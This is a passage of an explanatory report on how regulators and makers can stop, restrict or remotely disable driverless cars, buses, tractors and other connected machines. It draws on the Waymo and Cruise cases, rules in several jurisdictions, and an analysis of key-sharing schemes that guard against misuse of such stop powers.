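- *11 November:* The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, and Waymo suspends its freeway rides in every market.
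- *17 November:* The DMV's order becomes public.
- *19 November:* Waymo files two recalls with the federal safety regulator, NHTSA.

The manoeuvre on Interstate 280 was a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to open a gap ahead where people can clear debris or deal with a crash. Several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars before it stayed back. Freedom Bunker reports that the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

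The DMV's legal ground was an "imminent hazard". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of causing severe injury unless the regulator restricts or stops operations before finishing its investigation. The definition does not require that anyone has already been hurt. Waymo stressed that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, but the DMV based its finding on repeated incursions into places where people were working. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the incursions had continued despite restrictions and corrective measures after the May incidents.

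The DMV's order barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways but left the rest of the company's permits in force. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and the company can test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel. The California Public Utilities Commission approves the passenger service separately, most recently on 14 August (CPUC, 2026), and the DMV's order doesn't cancel that approval.

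Banning the cars only from construction zones would have been more precise but hard to enforce, because the ban would have relied on the same software that had let the cars enter those zones. The software had failed to recognise the zones or had given priority to avoiding other hazards. Freeways are easy to mark on a map, which may be why the DMV chose the broader restriction, although it hasn't given this reason.

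Waymo's own pause went beyond the order to include Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman welcomed California's firmer approach and expected the loss of airport trips to hurt the business most.

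### What Waymo has to prove

The freeway restriction has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the DMV considers lifting it. Under the rules, the company submits data on how it has corrected the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. But the rules set no deadline for the DMV's decision and no minimum amount of evidence.

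Waymo would need about 3,000 error-free encounters with freeway construction zones to show with 95% confidence that its cars mishandle fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. As long as its driverless cars stay off freeways, it would have to collect those encounters with a person behind the wheel, in simulation or on closed tracks. If it changed the software substantially halfway through, the earlier encounters would be weaker evidence of how the new version performs.

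Installing an update is not enough to show that a problem has been fixed. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones again just over three months after they began returning to freeways with new software. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is examining a similar question about Waymo's cars and school buses. Most of the violations involving school buses came after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

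One of the two recalls filed on 19 November concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November, the day of the incident on Interstate 280. The latest reports, including SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, describe the ban as still in force after the recalls.

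The freeway recall also gives the DMV another legal ground for suspension, because California's rules allow it to suspend a permit immediately for any car with an open federal recall of its driving system. The DMV could therefore take the affected cars off ordinary streets too, though there is no sign that it plans to.

### The suspension of Cruise in 2023

The DMV went much further against Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, as a minimal risk manoeuvre would normally require. Its software had not recognised that she was underneath, so the car dragged her about 6 metres.

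On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise said it learned of the suspension at 10:30 that morning, according to techyes' *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023), and it stopped its driverless service in San Francisco. Two days later it paused driverless operations across the country.

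A suspension may end a business even if the regulator can lift it. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, and its chief executive resigned the same month. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, and the driverless service never returned to California.

A narrow restriction works only if the regulator can trust the company to report honestly what its cars do. The DMV had accused Cruise of misleading it, but there was no such finding against Waymo. The DMV also has more power now than it did when it dealt with Cruise. In August 2023, after earlier incidents, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can order limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather.

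### California's current powers

The rules give the DMV a slow procedure and a fast one for suspending, revoking or restricting a commercial permit:

| | With notice | Immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grounds | Lapsed insurance, late reports, an unreasonable risk | An imminent hazard, an open recall, misrepresented safety information |
| Takes effect | After 30 days | At once |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days |
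| Hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| During the wait | The company can keep operating | The order stays in force |

If Waymo received its order on 11 November, it had until 16 November, the day before the public learned of the restriction, to request a hearing. The hearing would then have to take place by 7 December. It is conducted by the director of the DMV or an officer the director appoints from the department's staff, so the same agency issues the order and hears the objection. The news reports don't mention a request from Waymo.

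Police officers can't suspend a permit, but since 1 July 2026 they have been able to issue a *notice of noncompliance* when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The notice records the time, the place, the alleged violation and whether the car was driving itself. The company has to send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it urgent. The DMV can then demand more data, such as video and sensor records, and use the data to support an order.

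Emergency officials can act more quickly through *emergency geofencing*. They identify an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid, such as the area around a fire, and the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

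The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that an earlier draft defined the duty differently, and that the DMV changed it after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the underlying statute. Cars already inside the area must leave, but the rules set no deadline for doing so. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 1.7 km in two minutes, so it could enter the area and stop in front of a fire engine before it receives the instruction.

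Officials can also reach the company through a voice link in the car, which the company must answer within 30 seconds. That may be quick enough for a car blocking a street, but a car travelling at 65 mph covers about 870 metres in that time, so the officers on Interstate 280 had little choice but to use their own vehicles.

### Texas, Britain and Wuhan

Texas long let driverless cars operate without a special state permit. Under a 2025 law, companies need authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run a commercial driverless service, and the department can restrict, suspend or revoke it if the vehicles endanger the public. The state's general administrative law entitles permit holders to notice and a hearing, and they normally have 30 days to challenge a final decision in court. Cities can't impose their own rules on driverless cars, so a city that wants them off its streets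 has to persuade the state.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation of a type of self-driving vehicle. If it suspends the authorisation of a privately owned car with a steering wheel, the owner may still drive the car but can no longer legally rely on it to drive itself. A company can ask a court to review a decision it considers unlawful, normally within three months. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services under separate permits before then.

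City authorities in China supervise road tests and trial services under national rules from 2021. The rules direct them to end a trial if it poses a major safety risk, or if a test vehicle commits a serious traffic offence or is mainly to blame for a crash that kills or severely injures someone. In Wuhan, where Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the roads in March 2026, a company could challenge the decision to end its trial by asking for an administrative review within 60 days or, generally, by suing within six months. As with California's immediate orders, neither step normally suspends the decision.

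### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers stops by the people overseeing an AI system, not by regulators. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. The article doesn't specify how quickly a system must stop or what a safe state is for a particular machine.

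High-risk systems are either AI systems with listed uses, such as safety components in road traffic management, or AI safety components in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts and medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars approved under EU vehicle law or to drones certified under aviation law, but EU lawmakers have to take its requirements into account when they write new rules for those products. For robots, the 2026 amendments appear to leave the detailed requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which has its own rules on stopping. The AI Act's stop function is therefore unlikely to be the one used to stop a delivery robot or a robotaxi.

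### Permits that machines can read

A permit could instead be a signed file that the cars check. It would list the holder, the vehicles, the permitted areas and road types, the hours and an expiry time. To ban Waymo from freeways, the DMV would publish a new version that no longer lists them. Each car would verify the signature, plan its routes accordingly and return a signed receipt.

Parts of this already exist. In 2018, Los Angeles created the Mobility Data Specification, a data format that lets a city publish speed limits and no-parking zones for rental scooters so that the companies' software can read them. EU countries must publish their restricted drone zones in a common digital format. Most small drones sold under the EU rules must warn the pilot about these zones but don't have to prevent the pilot from flying into them.

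How much time a machine-readable permit saves depends on which step is slow. In the Waymo case, the DMV took six days from the first November incident to issue its order, and Waymo suspended its freeway rides the same day. A machine-readable permit would have saved less than one day out of seven. It would help more with emergency geofencing, where the official may identify the area by a street address, a junction or coordinates, and someone at the company may have to type it in. A standard digital message could cut this from two minutes to a few seconds.

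Verification would probably improve more than speed. If every car sent a receipt, the regulator could see, for example, that four out of 4,000 had not loaded the new permit, and could order the company to bring those four in. But a receipt shows only that a car has loaded the permit, so the regulator would still need location records to check that the car complies with it.

Such a permit is also only as precise as the car's data about its surroundings, so it wouldn't have made a ban on driving in construction zones easier to enforce.

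#### Due process

Automatic enforcement would remove the time company staff have to read an order and call the regulator if something looks wrong. It wouldn't remove a legal right, because California's immediate orders already take effect before a hearing. When the regulator gives 30 days' notice, there is no reason to give up this check. In an emergency, an automatic restriction could lapse after about a day unless a second official confirmed it, so the company wouldn't have to wait up to 21 days for a hearing to correct an obvious error.

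#### Mistaken orders

A machine follows the coordinates in an order, even if a person would know from the name "San Francisco" which city it meant. If an official left out the minus sign in San Francisco's longitude, the closed area would lie in the sea off eastern China, and the cars would keep driving towards the fire. An area drawn too large could remove robotaxis from a whole city and cause the kind of mass stop that the order was meant to prevent.

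The fleet's software should therefore reject an order for an area outside the official's territory and ask for confirmation if an order affects an unusually large number of cars. A restriction should also change where cars may go next instead of cutting their power. If a mistaken order only makes cars take a longer route, it does little harm before the regulator corrects it.

#### Conflicting jurisdictions

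The DMV, the Public Utilities Commission, NHTSA, the police and the city's emergency officials all have authority over a robotaxi in San Francisco. For ordinary permits, the car may do only what every responsible authority allows. If the DMV allows it to drive on a road but the commission doesn't allow it to carry passengers there, it can drive there empty.

The rule fails when one authority orders a movement that another forbids. Hogan asks what a Waymo should do if police direct it onto a freeway. An emergency order to leave an area could create the same conflict if the nearest way out is a freeway that the DMV has closed to the car. If the car followed its permit strictly, it would have no legal route and would stay inside the danger zone. The permit therefore needs to state which order takes priority, and the authorities have to agree on this before the emergency. For example, an evacuation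 order could override a road restriction as far as the next exit.

For now, the most useful step would be for regulators to publish restrictions as signed data and require companies to apply them within a fixed time and return receipts from their cars. The company would still operate the fleet, and its staff could catch an obvious mistake. If the regulator controlled the cars directly, it would save little time in a case like Waymo's and would become responsible for bringing every car to a safe place.

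## Misuse of remote stop and revocation powers

A remote stop meant for safety can also be used by mistake, for ransom, under government pressure or with stolen keys. Whoever controls a revocation authority's key can shut every robot in a fleet out of the buildings it serves. This risk is the main objection to remote stops, and the objection predates driverless taxis. Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria raised it about smart electricity meters, which let suppliers cut off power remotely, in their 2010 paper *Who controls the off switch?*

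In their worst case, an attacker takes over the central computer, switches off millions of meters and replaces the meters' keys. The supplier then can't switch them back on remotely, so electricians have to go from house to house. Revoking the credentials of a robot fleet could also take much longer to undo than stopping the robots. A false stop command to 1,000 delivery robots might interrupt work for an afternoon. If the attacker also revoked their credentials, a technician might have to visit each robot, which would take ten technicians ten days if each handled ten robots a day.

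### Who could misuse the power

| Holder | Source of the power | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A stolen key or a break-in at the operator | Ransom, disruption, theft |
| Insider | Normal access at work | Anger, money, or none if it is a mistake |
| Maker | The connection it keeps for updates and repairs | Unpaid bills, control over repairs, orders from its government |
| Government | Legal authority over the maker or the operator | Sanctions, policing, control of protests |

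A badly timed remote stop can leave a car on a level crossing, and stopping many vehicles at once can block a city's streets. A manufacturer or government could use these powers against a single customer, and outsiders might never notice. An insider may also do harm by blocking an urgently needed stop.

Signatures offer little protection against an insider who can issue valid commands, and none against a maker that uses its own key. Money.bg's *Yutong, които продават автобуси и в България, могат да блокират дистанционно возилата* mentions an allegation of this kind against Newag, a Polish train maker whose trains locked up after visits to a competitor's workshops. Newag has denied building in such a lock.

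Anderson and Fuloria also worried about government control. Britain planned to route all meter communications through a government centre, which would have let the government cut off individual households. They saw no immediate threat that it would do so as a punishment, but expected the possibility to make people uneasy. A right of appeal, like the one for operating permits, helps only after the machines have stopped.

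### Ruter's test of the Yutong buses

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. Fortune (2025) reports that engineers drove the buses into underground mines to block outside signals.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus's control system for the battery and power supply has a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card. Yutong uses this access for software updates and diagnostics, but "in theory" it could also stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, which the platform's provider has since dealt with.

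Ruter found a route to the power supply but, as Thubron points out in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*, did not report any attempt by Yutong to control a bus. The fear is that Yutong, the Chinese government or a hacker might one day use that route. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) adds that the systems were not particularly well concealed, which makes a deliberate hidden backdoor less likely.

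Yutong calls remote control of its buses "technically impossible". In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. It also says the connected unit has no link to the brakes or steering, according to DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*. This would not rule out a remote stop, because a bus also stops when it loses drive power, and Ruter's finding concerned the power supply. The DonanımHaber article also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers a remote shutdown technically possible but has no concrete evidence that anyone has attempted one.

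Yutong also points to a September 2026 audit by the consultancy EY for Movia, a Danish transit agency. According to The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*, Yutong scored top marks on several benchmarks, including compliance with UN cybersecurity standards. A maker can comply with such standards and still have access to its buses, so the audit is better evidence of how well Yutong protects its access than of what it could do with that access.

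The problem extends beyond Yutong. Movia's chief operating officer told NBC News that any electric bus or car with online software can in principle be deactivated remotely, and Ruter has stressed that its findings apply to connected vehicles in general. Singapore's transport authority says its existing Yutong buses can't receive wireless updates or remote commands. In August 2026 Norway proposed limiting public purchases of buses from countries with which it has no security agreement. The limit would reduce the risk of pressure from a foreign government, but it wouldn't help if someone stole a European maker's keys.

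VDL's bus avoids the risk because it has no wireless updates, so a mechanic has to install every security fix by hand. Ruter is building firewalls for the Yutong buses and delaying incoming signals so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. Bus-News reports that Ruter can also cut the connection by removing the SIM card, though Money.bg warns that this may disrupt other systems on board.

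### Tractors stolen from Ukraine

The best-known case in favour of remote locks is from spring 2022, when Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol and moved some of them about 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves found the machines locked when they tried to start them.

Much of this account comes from an unnamed Ukrainian businessman who spoke to CNN, whose report CTV News carried. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) partly supports it, reporting that the Swedish maker Väderstad, whose machines were also stolen, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines had been remotely locked. The trade magazine Farm Equipment says the dealer locked the machines, but The Drive notes that the reports don't identify who sent the command. DTN asked major equipment makers about the stolen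 machines for *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022) but had received no reply by its deadline.

The lock made the theft less profitable but didn't bring the machines back, and the thieves could still sell them for parts. Some experts thought hackers might unlock them. The case also alarmed critics of John Deere who were already disputing its restrictions on repairs. They argue that if someone can lock a combine in Chechnya, someone could lock one in Iowa for any reason. The reports contain no example of that, but the technical ability is the same, and a mistaken lock in harvest week could cost a farmer much of a year's income.

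### Breathalysers that could not be calibrated

In March 2026, cars fitted with Intoxalock breathalysers failed to start across the United States, although nobody is known to have sent them a stop command. Courts and licensing authorities require some drivers, typically after a drink-driving offence, to blow into such a device before the engine will start. Intoxalock serves about 150,000 drivers in 46 states, according to Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026). A service centre has to calibrate each device regularly, or the car stops working.

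After a cyberattack on 14 March, Intoxalock paused some of its systems as a precaution, and service centres could no longer calibrate its breathalyzers. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) reports that thousands of people were unable to drive. A week after the attack, Intoxalock estimated that 7–10% of its roughly 6,000 Connecticut customers, or 420 to 600 people, had needed a calibration (CT Mirror (2026)). This estimate may be low, because some drivers in the state must calibrate every 25 to 30 days. If all the Connecticut customers were on that schedule, at least 23% would have been due that week.

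Intoxalock apologised and promised to cover costs resulting directly from the pause, including towing. According to its log (Intoxalock, 2026), service centres could grant 10-day extensions from 18 March, except in Michigan and Washington, and calibrations resumed on 22 March.

In effect, each device had a lease that only the company's systems could renew. A 10-day grace period, stored in the device from the start, would have outlasted the eight-day interruption. It would also have let a driver with an inaccurate device keep driving for 10 more days, which is presumably why the deadline was strict.

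A theft alarm can cause the same problem. In late November 2025 hundreds of Porsches in Russia would not start, reportedly because their satellite tracking system mistook a lost connection for a theft (Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert*). A dealer suggested it might have been deliberate, but The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars After* (2025) found no evidence for this. Porsche said the system was a country-specific version for which it was not responsible (heise online's *Porsche in Russia*), and the cause remained unknown. Some owners started their cars by disconnecting the battery for up to 10 hours, which a thief could presumably also do.

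### Limiting what one key can do

A stolen key does less damage if it allows only one kind of command. With separate keys, the stop key can only be used to order a machine into a safe state. A thief could use it to cause a traffic jam, but not to install software or lock the owner out. Makers can keep the update key offline most of the time because they can plan their updates, but the stop key must always be available.

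Separating the power to stop a machine from the power to update it works only if an ordinary update can't change the controller that checks stop commands. Otherwise, anyone with the update key could alter the controller and stop the machine. The separation also requires a second set of keys and procedures, and a fault in the protected controller may require a visit to a workshop.

A rate limit on stop commands gives the operator time to notice misuse. If the device that holds the stop key signs at most 20 commands a minute, a thief needs 50 minutes to stop 1,000 cars, and an operator who reacts after 5 minutes can limit the number stopped to 100. The protected hardware has to enforce the limit, because a thief who copies the key can sign commands as fast as any computer allows. The limit also slows a genuine emergency stop, so the operator needs a second route, with more approvals, for stopping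 the whole fleet at once.

Recovery after an attack can be slow. Anderson and Fuloria suggest that a regulator might be able to use its key to move only a few thousand customers a day to another supplier. At 4,000 a day, moving a company's four million customers would take 1,000 days.

Advance notice is a simpler safeguard when a withdrawal isn't urgent, such as one for lapsed insurance. The two researchers propose that a meter warn its user and wait about 14 days before switching to prepayment, so that an attack becomes obvious before it takes effect.

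The machine can also delay a commanded stop if it is in a dangerous place. A driverless car on a level crossing should clear the tracks first, whoever sent the command. General Motors' OnStar service has a milder safeguard. According to OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*, it can slow a stolen car to idle speed while the brakes and steering keep working, and prevent it from restarting.

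A car may be wrong to refuse a remote stop if its sensors have failed, so a controller separate from the main computer should make the decision, and it should be able to delay the stop only for a fixed time. With a 20-second limit, a car moving at 15 metres per second would travel up to 300 metres further. An emergency button on the machine itself should bypass the delay, since the person pressing it can usually see the danger.

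### How many people should approve a stop

Suppose that three people hold keys for a fleet-wide stop. Each is reachable in time with a probability of 0.9, and a thief obtains each key with a probability of 0.01 in a given year. If any two of the three must sign, the probability that a genuine stop goes through is

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972,

and the probability that a thief has enough keys to misuse it is

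3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The other rules follow in the same way:

| Signatures required | Genuine stop succeeds | Thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 2.97% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All 3 | 72.9% | 0.0001% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.001% |

Requiring two of three signatures instead of one makes misuse about 100 times less likely and reduces the share of genuine stops that succeed by less than 3 percentage points. Requiring all three reduces misuse further, but more than a quarter of genuine stops would fail. Requiring three of five prevents misuse better than two of three and lets more genuine stops succeed, but it needs five trained people on call.

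These figures hold only if the signers are independent. If they work in the same office or keep their keys in the same software, one break-in may give a thief all the keys. An additional 0.1% chance of this would raise the risk under the two-of-three rule from 0.03% to 0.13%. Shared failures also reduce availability. If a phone network outage makes every signer unreachable in one emergency out of 20, the success rate falls from 97.2% to 92.3%. The signers should therefore use different networks and devices, and preferably work for different organisations.

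In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of encryption experts, had to annul its online election because a trustee lost his part of the decryption key (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Three trustees each held one part, and all three parts were needed to count the votes. The association had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out (heise online, *WTF*). For the repeat election, it required only two of the three trustees and, as Turner reports, adopted clearer written procedures for them. Two trustees acting together could now read the votes, which the old rule had prevented.

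Waiting for approval would take too long when a robot is about to hit someone, so one supervisor should be able to stop one machine. The harm from misusing this power is small, and a colleague can soon undo it. Stopping a whole fleet or revoking all its credentials should require two signatures. Restarting the fleet should also require two, because otherwise a thief acting alone could cancel a justified stop.

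### Public logs and recovery keys

A public log makes secret misuse harder. The operator records each command in a log it can't later change, and the machine carries out a command only if it comes with proof that it was logged. A maker could still lock a customer's tractor, but the log would contain evidence of it. Some browsers already require proof that website certificates have been logged.

The log also adds a point of failure. If a machine required proof that a command had been logged, nobody could stop it while the log server was down, so emergency stops should be logged afterwards. Revocations and locks can usually wait for the log entry. The log could also compromise privacy, since its entries might show which farmer is behind on payments. The operator could publish only a digest of each command and show the full text to the customer and an auditor.

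To recover from the theft of its everyday key, a maker needs another key that the thief doesn't have. It can store a second public key in every machine, keep the matching private key offline in a vault, and use that private key to authorise a replacement for the stolen one. Anderson and Fuloria cite Microsoft Windows as an example, but warn that this may not be enough if the attacker works for the company.

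Fetching the recovery key from the vault can take hours, and a company that never rehearses this may find that the key no longer works. A stolen recovery key is also worse than a stolen everyday key, because the thief could lock the owner out for good. It makes sense to split the recovery key among several people, so that using it takes two of three holders or three of five.

Giving a rival supplier a key that can rescue the meters creates a different risk, because a thief who steals that key can take them over. The two researchers therefore suggest requiring two companies, or one company and the regulator, to act together. Giving every owner an emergency "on" switch would not work either. Criminals could use it to get unpaid electricity from a prepayment meter, and it would have let the thieves in Chechnya start the tractors.

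### Which machines need a remote stop

The simplest protection is to have no remote stop, and for some machines that is the best choice. As an example with invented figures, misuse of a fleet-wide stop might cause €20 million of harm, while two genuine stops a year would each prevent €50,000 of harm. If any one of three keys can trigger the stop, it prevents about €100,000 of harm a year, but the expected annual harm from misuse is €594,000, so having no stop would be better. If two of the three keys are required, the stop prevents €97,000 of harm a year and the expected harm from misuse falls to €6,000, or €26,000 with the shared weakness described above, so the stop is worth having.

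A remote stop prevents much less harm if every vehicle has a driver who can brake. If it prevented only €2,000 of harm a year, even the two-of-three version would cost more than it saved.

| Machine | Who can stop it on the spot | Remote power worth having |
|---|---|---|
| City bus with a driver | The driver | None |
| Tractor with a driver | The driver | A lock against restarting after a theft |
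| Factory robot arm | Workers with a stop button | None from outside the factory |
| Delivery robot | Perhaps a passer-by | A supervised stop, one robot at a time |
| Driverless taxi | Perhaps a passenger | A stop for one car, and a staged stop for the fleet with two approvals |
| Drone | Nobody | Landing or return, with a forced descent only for its pilot |

A remote stop might help if someone hijacked a bus, but hijackings are rare, and the same connection would expose all of Ruter's roughly 300 Yutong buses to misuse at once. For the tractor, a lock that can engage only when the engine is off protects against theft without stopping anyone in the middle of a field or on a road.

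The case against a remote stop command is weakest where nobody is on board. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine should be able to stop it. Removing the command would also leave a risk of malicious stops, because a robot that halts when its heartbeat signal fails will halt when someone jams its radio. However, a jammer usually affects only nearby machines, while a stolen fleet key can affect the whole fleet, across every city.
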